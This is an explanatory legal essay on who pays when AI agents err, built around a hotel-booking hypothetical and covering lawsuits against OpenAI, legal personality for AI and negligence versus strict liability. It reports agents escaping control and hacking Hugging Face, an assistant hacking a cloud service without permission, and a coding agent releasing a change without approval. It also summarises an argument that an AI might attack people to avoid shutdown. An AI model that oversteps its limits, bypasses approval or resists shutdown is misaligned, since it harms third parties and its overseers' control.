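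Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. In 2017, a California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint despite knowing the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids and threw out a $465 million judgment. Public nuisance would be a poor fit for Ana's room rate, because a correct price for one booking is not a right she shares with the public.

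California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If the court counted only 80 incidents, two defendants would pay $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. Penalties can be much larger when each misleading statement counts as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for the many misleading claims it made in marketing pelvic mesh.

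Hugging Face may get none of the money California recovers from OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the state as asking for the return of money that people and organisations lost. But the California Supreme Court held in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that restitution under the Unfair Competition Law covers only what the defendant took from the victim. Hugging Face spent money on the cleanup but paid nothing to OpenAI. Civil penalties go to the state and the county. Hugging Face would probably have to sue for itself to recover its costs.

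*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. The presence of the same problem at other labs might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable. It does not help against the claim of deception, which depends on whether what OpenAI told the public was true.

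The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If so, even an attorney general with legal powers and a large staff can struggle to get records from an AI company, and a guest with a $210 claim would have more trouble.

### Cases that nobody brings

An authority that can act for everyone can also decide not to act. The FTC had about 1,300 employees in 2024 to cover competition and consumer protection across the US economy. Its chair, Ferguson, told senators in April that it should not be an all-purpose AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). The trade publication Forkast reported that the agency had concentrated on companies' claims about their AI and had yet to apply its newer policies to the behaviour of agents in use. Forkast also cited a July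 report in which the Congressional Research Service found no federal guidance specifically about AI agents.

Politics can also affect which cases an authority chooses. President Trump fired the FTC's Democratic commissioners, and senators questioned the remaining Republicans about their independence at a hearing (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). In July, the FTC proposed a policy against AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. An executive order had directed it to publish a statement on the subject (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wants the agency to drop the proposal and return to protecting consumers (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

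The usual reply is that the United States has many enforcers. If the FTC ignores a problem, any state attorney general, from either party, can take it up. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI in June, five months before California's Democratic attorney general did. Florida's suit accuses the company of deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance through ChatGPT, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's told the company to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

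This works only if states keep their powers. The executive order behind the FTC's July proposal also directed the agency to explain when federal law overrides certain state laws on AI. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) responds that the text of section 5 does not override any state law, and that state consumer laws remain valid unless they actually conflict with it.

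Having many enforcers also does not guarantee that any will take an ordinary case. All these state actions are against one famous company, and most followed a dramatic incident. An elected attorney general has less to gain from pursuing a hotel chain over its room rates. Britain partly addresses this by letting certain consumer groups, including Which?, file a "super-complaint" about a market that is harming consumers. The CMA must publish a response within 90 days and give reasons, even if it decides to do nothing.

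### Money for the person let down

Public enforcement can return large sums. Senator Ted Cruz credited the FTC with returning $3.2 billion to consumers in a single year, according to *FTC oversight hearing* (2026), a summary of the April hearing. In *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) said the agency had obtained more than $1.5 billion for consumers under a law on online subscriptions. Of that, $1.5 billion came from a single settlement with Amazon over how it signed people up for Prime. The total is therefore little evidence of what happens to customers of smaller companies, or to those whose complaints aren't covered by such a specific law.

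British results may be more modest. Since it gained its direct powers, the CMA has opened 14 investigations, secured £760,000 in refunds and imposed £4.7 million in fines, according to AI CERTs, which sells AI training. If those unofficial figures are right, refunds come to about £1 for every £6 in fines.

Fines can still protect future customers by deterring carelessness, and an authority's work can help people who sue for themselves. In the EU, for instance, a consumer can use one country's final decision against a business as evidence in another country. An investigation may also uncover records that a private claimant could not have obtained, although the authority may keep them confidential.

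A complaint from Ana to the attorney general could lead to an order that stops the hotel chain from misquoting prices, but she might wait years for a refund, if one came at all. A small-claims court could award her the $210 much sooner, but the chain would still be free to misquote prices to the next guest. She can use both routes, because a complaint to an authority does not normally stop her from bringing her own claim.

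## The view that the agent itself should be a party

A guest misled by a hotel's AI agent can seek redress from the hotel or the company behind the software, or turn to a public authority. Some scholars would also let the guest seek redress from the AI agent itself. The agent would pay for its broken promises out of its own funds, and under some proposals it could also sue people who broke promises to it.

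The law already treats many nonhuman things as persons. A company can own a building and sue its tenants, and New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personality in 2017. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, and lawmakers can grant some of these and withhold others. They could let an AI agent make contracts and be sued without giving it the right to vote.

### What the agent would need

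Legal personality for the agent would not be enough to help Ana in version A, where the hotel charged more than its agent had quoted. She could collect on a judgment against the agent only if it owned money or someone had set money aside for it.

She would also have to know which agent to sue. A software company might run one model for 1,000 hotels, start a fresh copy for every guest and later replace the model. "The agent" could then mean the model, the hotel's version of it or a copy that ran for four minutes. An AI agent would need a registration number that stayed with its fund through every software update, just as a company keeps its number when its staff change.

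Somebody would have to receive court papers for the agent, hire its lawyer and decide whether to settle. Companies have directors, and the Whanganui River has two human representatives, one chosen by the Crown and one by Māori tribes. The hotel would be an awkward choice to represent its own agent, because it would gain whenever the agent took the blame.

An agent that sued would also have to show a loss of its own. If a hotel turns Ana away, her assistant loses nothing. American courts would probably also require Congress to have clearly authorized such suits. In Naruto v. Slater (2018), a case about a monkey that had photographed itself, a federal appeals court held that animals can sue only under statutes that plainly allow it. The AI AGENT Act's clause on complaints by a "custodial user agent" is hardly plain enough.

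### Chopra and White's argument

Chopra and White began by arguing, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), that software could have authority to make contracts for its operator without being a legal person. Seng and Tan explain that supporters of this idea rely on the rule that a legal agent does not need full legal capacity. For example, a child can bind a parent to a contract that the child could not make for herself.

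Chopra and White thought that agency law described such software better than the idea of a tool. People give a legal agent authority so that the agent can make decisions they might have made differently. A booking agent that chooses a price or offers an extra does much the same for a hotel.

They also thought that lawmakers could go further and make software a legal person. They saw this as a practical choice that doesn't require agreement on whether a program has a mind. Ships and companies are the usual precedents. A claimant can have a court seize a ship and sell it to pay for the damage from a collision, even if the owner is abroad.

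Seng and Tan reply that a child who acts for a parent must at least understand the job and agree to do it. They add that people stand behind every ship and company. Suing a ship is worthwhile because it has resale value. An AI agent without assets would be a much less useful defendant.

### A fund for the agent's dealings

Under Roman law, enslaved people and children under their father's authority could not own property, but both often traded. The owner or father could set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, for them to manage. An unpaid trader could then sue the owner or father, usually for no more than the amount in the fund plus any benefit the defendant had received from the deal. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a "digital peculium" for AI agents.

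With a fund of this kind, the hotel would know the most it could lose, and guests would know that some money backed the agent's promises. But Roman law did not always limit claims to the fund. Someone who ordered a deal, or put an enslaved person in charge of a business, could owe the whole debt. A hotel that puts an AI agent in charge of its bookings looks more like the second case, so even under the Roman rules it might have to pay Ana in full.

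The European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to study several similar ideas for robots. One was compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a compensation fund for damage that no policy covered. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund might get limited liability in return. A public register would give each robot a number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the fund's limits on payouts for property damage, and who had contributed.

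The last idea on the list was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution also said that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible. Its definition of a smart robot took account of the robot's physical form, so it might not have covered a hotel's booking software.

### Twenty guests and a $1,000 bond

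Suppose the law made the hotel's AI agent a legal person, solely responsible for its promises. The hotel deposits $1,000 in advance as a bond to pay claims. The agent then quotes the wrong rate to 20 guests, including Ana, and each loses $210.

The claims come to $4,200. If the guests share the bond in proportion to their losses, each recovers $50, or about 24 cents on the dollar. That leaves each guest short by $160, and the group by $3,200. If the fund paid claims in the order they arrived, the first four guests would get all their money back, the fifth would get $160 and the other 15 would get nothing.

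The hotel has collected $4,200 more than its agent quoted and lost a $1,000 bond, so the agent's mistake has left it $3,200 better off.

If a chain's agent made the same mistake with 50,000 guests, a $1,000 bond would pay each of them two cents. A bond large enough to pay them all in full would tie up $10.5 million, and the chain would lose the main attraction of limited liability.

### The danger of a liability shield

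Critics of the Parliament's suggestion warned that companies would use electronic persons to avoid liability. A business could give its riskiest work to an agent with little money and leave the agent to face the claims. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, but they do so rarely and unpredictably. If an agent kept running without anyone in control, there might be nobody else to sue. Once its account was empty, a court could not imprison it or get a meaningful apology from it instead.

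The collapse of the International Tin Council in 1985 showed how an artificial person can protect its creators from liability. Governments had set up the council to support the price of tin, and it borrowed heavily to do so. When the price fell, it could not repay its loans. Its creditors sued the governments, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in 1989 that the debts belonged to the council alone.

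The hotel could try something similar without any new law, by having a subsidiary with almost no assets run its booking agent. Seng and Tan discuss a proposal from Emad Dahiyat, a legal scholar, to make every business use its AI agents through a company. The company would have to disclose the agents' contract terms and explain what they do. It would also have a registration number, a bank account and directors, but guests would still go unpaid if it had too little money.

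Supporters of electronic personality can reply that the law should require insurance, or make the deployer pay whatever the agent cannot. Either rule would get Ana her $210. The table is based on the assumption that the insurance is large enough to cover all 20 claims.

| Who must pay | Ana receives | The 20 guests still lose | The hotel's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone, from its bond | $50 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
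| The agent, then an insurer | $210 | Nothing | $3,200 minus the premium, unless the insurer reclaims it |
| The agent, then the hotel without limit | $210 | Nothing | Nothing |
| The hotel alone | $210 | Nothing | Nothing |

The reply answers the worry about unpaid victims, but it makes the agent's legal personality largely unnecessary. Unlimited back-up liability puts the hotel in the same position as if the law treated the agent's promises as the hotel's own. Insurance does not require personality either. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates crash victims and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, even though the car is not a legal person. Likewise, California requires most car dealers to hold a $50,000 bond, which customers can claim against if a dealer defrauds them.

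A fund would be more useful where nobody else can or will pay. For example, restaurants may not be able to identify the developer of a bot that reserves tables, but they could refuse reservations from any bot without a registered bond. A bond could also help Ana recover her $500 in version B, where the provider's terms might cap her claim at $240 or less. If no other user had a claim, a $1,000 bond could pay her in full.

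### Salib and Goldstein's case for contract rights

A newer argument, made in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), concerns future AI systems that are at least as capable as people and pursue their own goals. Under present law, such a system would have no rights. The company that owns it could switch it off, and nobody would have to keep a promise made to it. Salib and Goldstein argue that the system would then have reason to attack people before they disabled it, and people would have reason to attack first.

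They illustrate this with a simple game. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000 points, and if both hold back, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

Contracts give humans and AI systems an alternative to attacking each other. An AI system could offer a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce that bargain, although no court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity. If each trade is worth three points to each side, both have 5,001 points after 1,667 trades, which is more than either could get from a surprise attack.

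Salib and Goldstein would add two more rights to make the contracts worth having. Without property rights, the owner could take whatever the system earned. Without the right to sue over deliberate harm, people could threaten to destroy the system instead of bargaining with it. Companies already have all three rights.

The figure of 1,667 trades does not account for the possibility that a gain next year may be worth less than one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just raise the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would add up to only 3,000 points, and attacking would still yield more. For trading to be the better choice, the discount has to be below 0.06% per trade. That is plausible for systems that trade thousands of times a day, but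 not for ones that make a large bargain every few years.

People must also continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein compare an advanced AI system to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because that half-hour is worth $500 to her. The system might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its scarce chips for more valuable work. They concede that this reasoning fails if the scarce resource is energy, because people need energy to live.

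Their proposal would do little for Ana now, since her assistant and the hotel's agent have no projects of their own to pay for. But it suggests an answer to the complaint that liability cannot deter software. A system that expects its owner to switch it off has little more to lose, but one that owns property and needs it for its goals could have a reason to avoid owing damages.

### Where governments stand in 2026

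Singapore and England both start from the position that AI agents are not persons. IMDA wrote in its May discussion paper that AI agents "cannot be meaningfully held accountable for harm". According to Rajah & Tann's *IMDA Issues Discussion Paper on Allocation of Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, the legal experts behind the paper agreed that AI agents therefore cannot be legal agents either. IMDA's paper makes no specific policy recommendations and does not discuss insurance, so it leaves open whether Singapore should require insurance for AI agents.

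In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce said in a legal statement on AI harms, published on July 7, that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, but they are likely to take it seriously.

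Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UKJT's view that a developer or deployer would very probably be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. If nobody was at fault and no other rule applies, the victim bears the loss. IMDA's group left open who should pay for unforeseeable harm. Compulsory insurance or a fund could cover such losses without making the software a legal person.

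The European Commission never proposed electronic personality, and in October 2020 the European Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. In the United States, an AI system cannot own property or owe damages, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against giving AI legal personality, so supporters there would first have to get those laws repealed.

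Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would list each AI agent as a "legal object" without legal personality, tied to at least one identified person or company. Ana could look up the hotel's agent and find out whom to sue. Getting her $210 would then depend on whether that company could pay, not on the size of the agent's bond.

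## Whether people outside the contract can claim

In version A, the hotel's AI agent promised an airport pickup for Ana's mother. The hotel refused to provide it, and she paid $60 for a taxi. The hotel made its contract with Ana, so even if the agent's promise binds the hotel, a court would still have to decide whether her mother can claim.

Ana's mother gave nothing for the hotel's promise, which is an argument against letting her claim. The hotel could not have sued her if Ana had failed to pay, so it seems one-sided to let her sue the hotel. A business also wants to know how many people might bring claims over one booking. And if Ana's mother had rights of her own, Ana might have to ask her before swapping the pickup for a late checkout.

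The argument for letting Ana's mother claim is that she is the one who lost money. Ana has a contract but did not pay for the taxi, so a court might award her only a token sum. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 4 in essence*, a summary for students of contract law, describes the complaint that this creates a legal "black hole". The hotel can break its promise at almost no cost, although both sides intended Ana's mother to benefit.

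### Intended beneficiaries in the United States

American courts have let some outsiders enforce contracts since the 19th century. In Lawrence v. Fox (1859), Holly lent Fox $300, and Fox promised to pay the same amount to Lawrence, whom Holly owed money. When Fox did not pay, New York's highest court let Lawrence sue him. In Seaver v. Ransom (1918), the same court extended this right to a niece whose aunt had owed her nothing. The dying aunt left her husband the use of her house for his lifetime, and in return he promised to leave money to the niece. When he died without changing his will, the court let the niece sue his estate.

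Under section 302 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute adopted in 1979, an "intended beneficiary" can enforce a promise, but an "incidental" one cannot. To count as intended, an outsider must show that giving her a right to performance would help carry out what the parties intended. She must also show either that keeping the promise would pay off money the promisee (the person who received the promise) owes her, or that the promisee meant to give her the benefit. The parties can agree that no outsider can enforce the promise.

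Ana's mother has a good case under this section. Ana wanted the pickup for her mother, much as the aunt wanted the money for her niece.

California's test is harder to pass. The California Supreme Court's *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC* (2019) requires an outsider to show that she would in fact benefit from the contract, that benefiting her was "a motivating purpose" of the parties and not just something they knew would happen, and that letting her sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

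Sharmalee Goonewardene said that ADP, her employer's payroll company, had miscalculated her wages. Although ADP's job was to calculate employees' pay, she could not enforce its contract with her employer, because an employer hires a payroll company mainly to save itself work and avoid penalties.

Ana's mother has a stronger claim than Goonewardene because Ana's only reason for wanting the pickup was her mother's convenience. The hotel could argue that its own purpose was to sell rooms, but a contract can have more than one motivating purpose. Letting the mother sue would also add little to the hotel's burden, since it had already agreed to send her a car.

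The cloud company's claim in IMDA's Singapore hypothetical would probably fail. Alice had told her assistant to ask before it opened sensitive data, and the assistant hacked into the cloud service without asking. Following her instruction would have protected the cloud company, but she gave it to protect herself, so the company is an incidental beneficiary at best.

### The English Act of 1999

Under the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term "purports to confer a benefit" on them. The second ground does not apply if the contract shows that the parties did not intend the outsider to be able to enforce the term. In either case, the contract must expressly identify the outsider by name, class or description.

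The wording of Ana's booking therefore matters. "Pickup for Ana's mother, arriving Friday at noon" identifies her mother, and "pickup for both guests" probably does too. "Free airport pickup" doesn't identify anyone, so her mother would probably have no claim, even if everyone knew she would be in the car.

The benefit also has to be part of the term's purpose. In Dolphin Maritime v Sveriges (2009), the High Court held that a term does not purport to benefit someone just because it leaves them better off. Ana's mother should meet this requirement, because the purpose of the term was to get her driven to the hotel.

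The hotel can prevent such claims by stating in its terms that only the person who books may enforce them. Many English businesses use a clause like this.

If Ana's mother has a right to enforce the contract, she can ask for the same remedies as a party to it, according to the Lord Chancellor's Department's official notes on the Act. Her right is subject to the contract's terms, so she may have to arbitrate if it sends disputes to arbitration. If the contract between Ana and the hotel is void, her mother cannot enforce it either.

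The Act also limits later changes to the contract, which could cause trouble for AI agents that keep renegotiating. Suppose Ana's assistant gives up the pickup in return for free breakfast. If her mother had already relied on the pickup, and the hotel knew or should have expected this, the change would not bind her mother unless she consented or the contract allowed it.

Ana could avoid most of these difficulties by giving her mother the $60 and adding it to her own claim for $210. The Act protects the hotel from having to pay twice. English courts have sometimes been more generous to people who book on behalf of their families. In Jackson v Horizon Holidays (1975), a father recovered £1,100 for a holiday that had disappointed his wife and children as well as him. The House of Lords later criticised part of the reasoning, but accepted that family holidays might need special treatment.

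Singapore has a similar statute. China's Civil Code is stricter, because an outsider can sue for breach only if the law or the contract lets them demand performance directly. Ana's mother would also struggle to claim in most of Canada, where courts have mainly let outsiders use a contract as a defence. In London Drugs v. Kuehne & Nagel (1992), two warehouse workers who damaged a transformer could rely on a $40 liability limit in their employer's contract with the transformer's owner.

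### Whether an AI agent's words can show intention

The American and English rules both refer to what the parties intended. In version A, two programs wrote the promise, so the hotel could argue that neither program intended to benefit anybody.

This argument is weak in England. The Act's test depends on what the term purports to do and what the contract shows, and courts read contracts as a reasonable person would. "Pickup for Ana's mother" has the same meaning whether a receptionist or a language model wrote it.

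In the United States, section 302 gives particular weight to what the promisee, Ana, wanted. If she told her assistant to arrange a car for her mother, the instruction shows her intention. IMDA's group thought that courts could "look through" an AI agent to the person behind it when it followed that person's instructions, but found it much harder to identify any human intention when the agent had departed from those instructions.

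The claim is weaker if Ana never mentioned a car and the hotel's agent offered one unprompted. She could still point out that she had asked for a trip for two, and that her assistant accepted the offer as part of arranging it. California's test would be harder to meet because it considers both parties' purpose, and perhaps nobody at the hotel had thought of providing a pickup.

Even there, a court would start with the contract's express terms and the circumstances in which the parties agreed to it. Under Goonewardene, the parties need not have considered whether an outsider could sue. A court that already treats the agent's words as the hotel's could reasonably use them to determine the hotel's purpose too. This is an inference from cases about bargains made by humans, so a court could reject it.

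An AI agent that says a lot could also give rights to people its deployer never thought about. Suppose a hotel's agent tells a company that "all 40 delegates can use the spa free of charge". In England, each delegate might then have a claim, because the sentence identifies a class and offers it a benefit. The hotel can protect itself by adding a fixed clause to every contract its agent makes, stating that outsiders cannot claim. Ana's assistant might accept such a clause without detecting that it removes her mother's claim.

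A promise made in the chat can also be missing from the booking. If the hotel's system records only two guests, three nights and a price, the hotel may argue that this record is the whole contract. Her mother would then have to persuade the court that the promise is part of the contract.

### Negligence and lost money

An outsider who cannot claim under the contract may try suing for negligence. Ana's mother would have to show that the hotel owed her a duty of care, that it set up or supervised its agent carelessly, and that this carelessness caused her loss. The kind of loss must also have been foreseeable.

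The exact chain of events usually does not have to be foreseeable. In an example from IMDA's paper, a company may not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might cause financial losses. However, it can be hard to distinguish the kind of harm from the way it happens.

Ana's mother might find it easier to prove that the hotel was careless than that it owed her a duty of care. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply to AI agents the American rules on negligently choosing or supervising someone who harms a third party. Under these rules, she could argue that the hotel chose software known to invent extras, or that nobody checked what it was promising.

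Her main difficulty is that she lost only money. Courts usually do not allow negligence claims for pure financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's own property. In Spartan Steel v Martin (1972), contractors carelessly cut a power cable and a factory had to stop melting metal. The English Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the lost profit on it, but refused £1,767 for four more batches it could have processed had the power stayed on. A single cut cable can cost every business in the area money, and the rule limits how many of them can sue.

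The main exception applies when someone has assumed responsibility towards the claimant. In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable reference for a client. The House of Lords held that a bank could owe a duty in such a case, but the agency's claim failed because this bank had given the reference "without responsibility". In White v Jones (1995), a solicitor was slow to prepare a new will and his client died before signing it. The client's two daughters each recovered the £9,000 they would have inherited, though neither had hired the solicitor.

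Other courts use different tests, but outsiders face similar difficulties. Singapore's highest court rejected a special rule for financial loss in Spandeck v DSTA (2007), but claimants there must still show a close enough relationship with the defendant. In Canada, Maple Leaf Foods recalled contaminated meat and left Mr. Sub sandwich shops without supplies. The Supreme Court held by five to four in 2020 that Maple Leaf owed the shops' owners no duty over their lost profits. Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Holds That Employee Cannot Bring Wage Claims* (2019) reports that Goonewardene also lost her negligence claim, because the payroll company owed her no duty of care over her wages.

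Ana's mother would have a better case if the hotel's agent had written to her directly to give her the driver's name and a meeting point. That would make it fairly clear that the hotel expected her to rely on the message. If the agent dealt only with Ana's assistant, her mother would have to argue that the hotel took responsibility for someone it never contacted.

She might still recover nothing in tort, because she might have taken the same $60 taxi if the hotel had never offered a pickup. If she had turned down a $20 shuttle because of the promise, her loss would be $40. A contract claim would give her the full $60 in both cases.

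Physical harm is different. If the hotel had sent a car and the driver had carelessly crashed it, her mother could claim for her injuries without a contract.

### The UK legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the most detailed officially backed account of how English law treats such claims. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind it, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it concerns harm that nobody caused deliberately and does not cover how AI systems form contracts. The Taskforce's account is therefore more useful to someone misled by a false statement than to someone who wants a promise enforced.

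For a chatbot's false statement, the taskforce considers whether a business made the statement, had it made on its behalf, or adopted it. A court would probably attribute a chatbot's statements to a business that presents the chatbot as speaking with the business's authority. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* gives the example of a chatbot on a company's website. The chatbot's developer probably would not count as making the statement, so Ana's mother should claim against the hotel rather than the company that built its agent.

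The taskforce's approach would probably lead to the same result as *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. But a business that presents a chatbot's answers as unchecked AI output may not be responsible for their accuracy. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* therefore advises businesses to warn customers that the output comes from AI and may be wrong. Such a warning should count for much less when the chatbot also takes bookings, because a hotel that accepts money from customers relying on its agent's answers is doing more than passing on text.

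A claimant also has to show that someone was careless. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce would look for carelessness in the design, testing and deployment of the chatbot. The hotel might have been careless if it never tested whether its agent promised services the hotel did not offer. If the hotel found out about the false promises and left the agent running, it might face a claim for deceit, which can cover recklessness about whether a statement is true.

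Under the rules on **vicarious liability**, an employer is liable when an employee commits a legal wrong in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a person and cannot commit a legal wrong. An employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses AI.

A business that replaces a receptionist with software could therefore leave outsiders worse off. If a receptionist misinformed Ana's mother, and the hotel owed her a duty, she would only have to prove that the receptionist was careless. If an AI agent misinformed her, she would have to prove that someone who chose, built or supervised it made a careless decision. The CMA, Britain's consumer regulator, compares AI agents with employees, but its guidance concerns consumer-protection law, not negligence.

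A defendant can be liable for breaching some duties without having been careless. A hospital, for example, has a "non-delegable" duty to keep its patients safe, so it could be liable for another company's faulty diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable precaution. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce added this point after consulting on a draft. Such a duty would be hard to extend to a missed airport pickup.

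Two summaries of the taskforce's conclusions about autonomous acts seem to conflict. Pinsent Masons reports that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A&O Shearman reports that courts may find it difficult to hold providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. Both can be right, because when users make fewer decisions, the developer becomes the obvious company to blame but may also find it harder to foresee what its system will do.

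The taskforce also thought that a company selling a tool for one narrow task was more likely to owe a duty than one supplying a general-purpose model, which people can use in many different ways. On that reasoning, the builder of a hotel booking agent is more exposed to claims than the developer of the model inside it. A company that sends out updates to fix risks may also be more likely to have assumed responsibility for those risks. A&O Shearman acknowledges that this could discourage updates, but thinks that leaving a known fault in place would usually be riskier.

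### Alice's assistant under two liability rules

IMDA uses a hypothetical to examine what happens when an agent harms strangers. Alice's assistant hacks a cloud company, and customers suffer identity theft as a result.

Under a negligence rule, the victims must first establish a duty, which IMDA's group doubted. They would then have to show which company had been careless:

- The model's developer should have trained it to follow instructions, built in safeguards against illegal acts, and told other companies about any remaining weaknesses.
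- The company that supplied the browser tool has a good defence because the tool worked correctly. It clicked where the model told it to click, although the supplier might have been expected to block a known harmful website.
- The company behind the assistant should have tested whether it obeyed users and avoided illegal acts, and given users a way to supervise it.
- Alice should meet the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". Her instruction to check with her first was one reasonable precaution.

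The cloud company had taken standard security measures. If it had been careless, a court could reduce the damages it received. The group also asked whether cloud companies should now be expected to guard specifically against AI agents, for example with tests that only humans can pass.

The assistant's written reasoning would help Alice, because it suggests that a clearer instruction would have made no difference. But the group warned that such reasoning is not always accurate.

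Members also disagreed about whether the harm was foreseeable. Hacking a company to reserve a place in a class could seem too extreme for anyone to expect. Other members argued that everyone knows AI agents behave unexpectedly, so developers and users should foresee surprises. Taken literally, that argument would make every kind of harm foreseeable, and the requirement would no longer rule out any claims.

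Real incidents may settle part of the disagreement. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after IMDA published its paper, so a company would now find it harder to argue that nobody could expect an agent to hack. The group also mentioned a milder incident, in which a coding agent that could not reach the head of engineering for approval found a way to release its change anyway.

Even so, if every company took reasonable care, the negligence rule would leave the cloud company and its customers to bear their own losses.

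Under a strict liability rule, they could recover their losses without proving that anyone was careless. In one version the group discussed, victims could claim from any of several companies, such as the model's developer or the company behind the assistant. Those companies would then argue over how to divide the cost. If the cloud company lost $90,000, it could recover the full amount from the assistant's provider, which might later get $30,000 back from the model's developer. The law could require one designated company to pay first so that victims don't face a long wait.

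The group was divided on this idea. Supporters wanted to spare victims the cost of proving what had gone wrong inside a complicated system. Opponents worried that companies would stay out of the market if they faced unlimited claims, and that users would take less care if somebody else always paid.

Members disagreed partly about how dangerous AI agents are. In Rylands v Fletcher (1868), water from a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the court held the owner liable even though he had not been careless. Some members likened the escaped water to an AI agent that escapes its instructions. Others did not want the law to class AI agents with dangerous substances.

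Opponents also objected that strict liability treats companies that test their agents the same as those that do not. Supporters replied that even a careful company chooses to release software it knows to be unpredictable. A simpler reply is that a careful company should have fewer accidents and so pay fewer claims. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as academics and private lawyers, but the paper does not identify who took which side.

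As a compromise, strict liability could apply only to high-risk uses or consumer products, have a maximum payout, or stop after a certain number of "hops" from the agent. If the limit were one hop, the cloud company could probably claim but the identity-theft victims could not. If only high-risk uses were covered, Ana's mother would probably get nothing, because booking a hotel is unlikely to count as one.

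*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes choosing the legal rule according to how the agent came to cause harm. Yao compares an agent that changes its own goals without checking with the user to an employee who abandons the job to pursue their own purposes, and would apply strict product liability. The companies that made Alice's assistant would then bear the cost of the hacking. Yao accepts that cases are harder to classify when the user set a broad goal and the agent chose the method.

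### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has adopted strict liability for defective AI, but only for certain kinds of loss. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

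Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes. For destroyed or corrupted data, any professional use rules out a claim. Companies cannot claim. Under the directive's preamble, neither pure economic loss nor a breach of privacy is enough by itself.

The directive would therefore not let Ana's mother recover her taxi fare or Ana recover the $210 overcharge. An agent that misquotes a price may not even count as defective, because the test concerns the safety people are entitled to expect.

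The cloud company could not claim either. Its customers would also have difficulty, because the assistant leaked their documents but did not destroy them. If the assistant had deleted someone's family photographs, the directive could cover the cost of recovering them.

Britain's equivalent law is narrower still. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not apply to software unless it is part of a physical product, although the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this. Extending the Act to software would not help Ana's mother, because the Act covers only death, injury and damage to private property.

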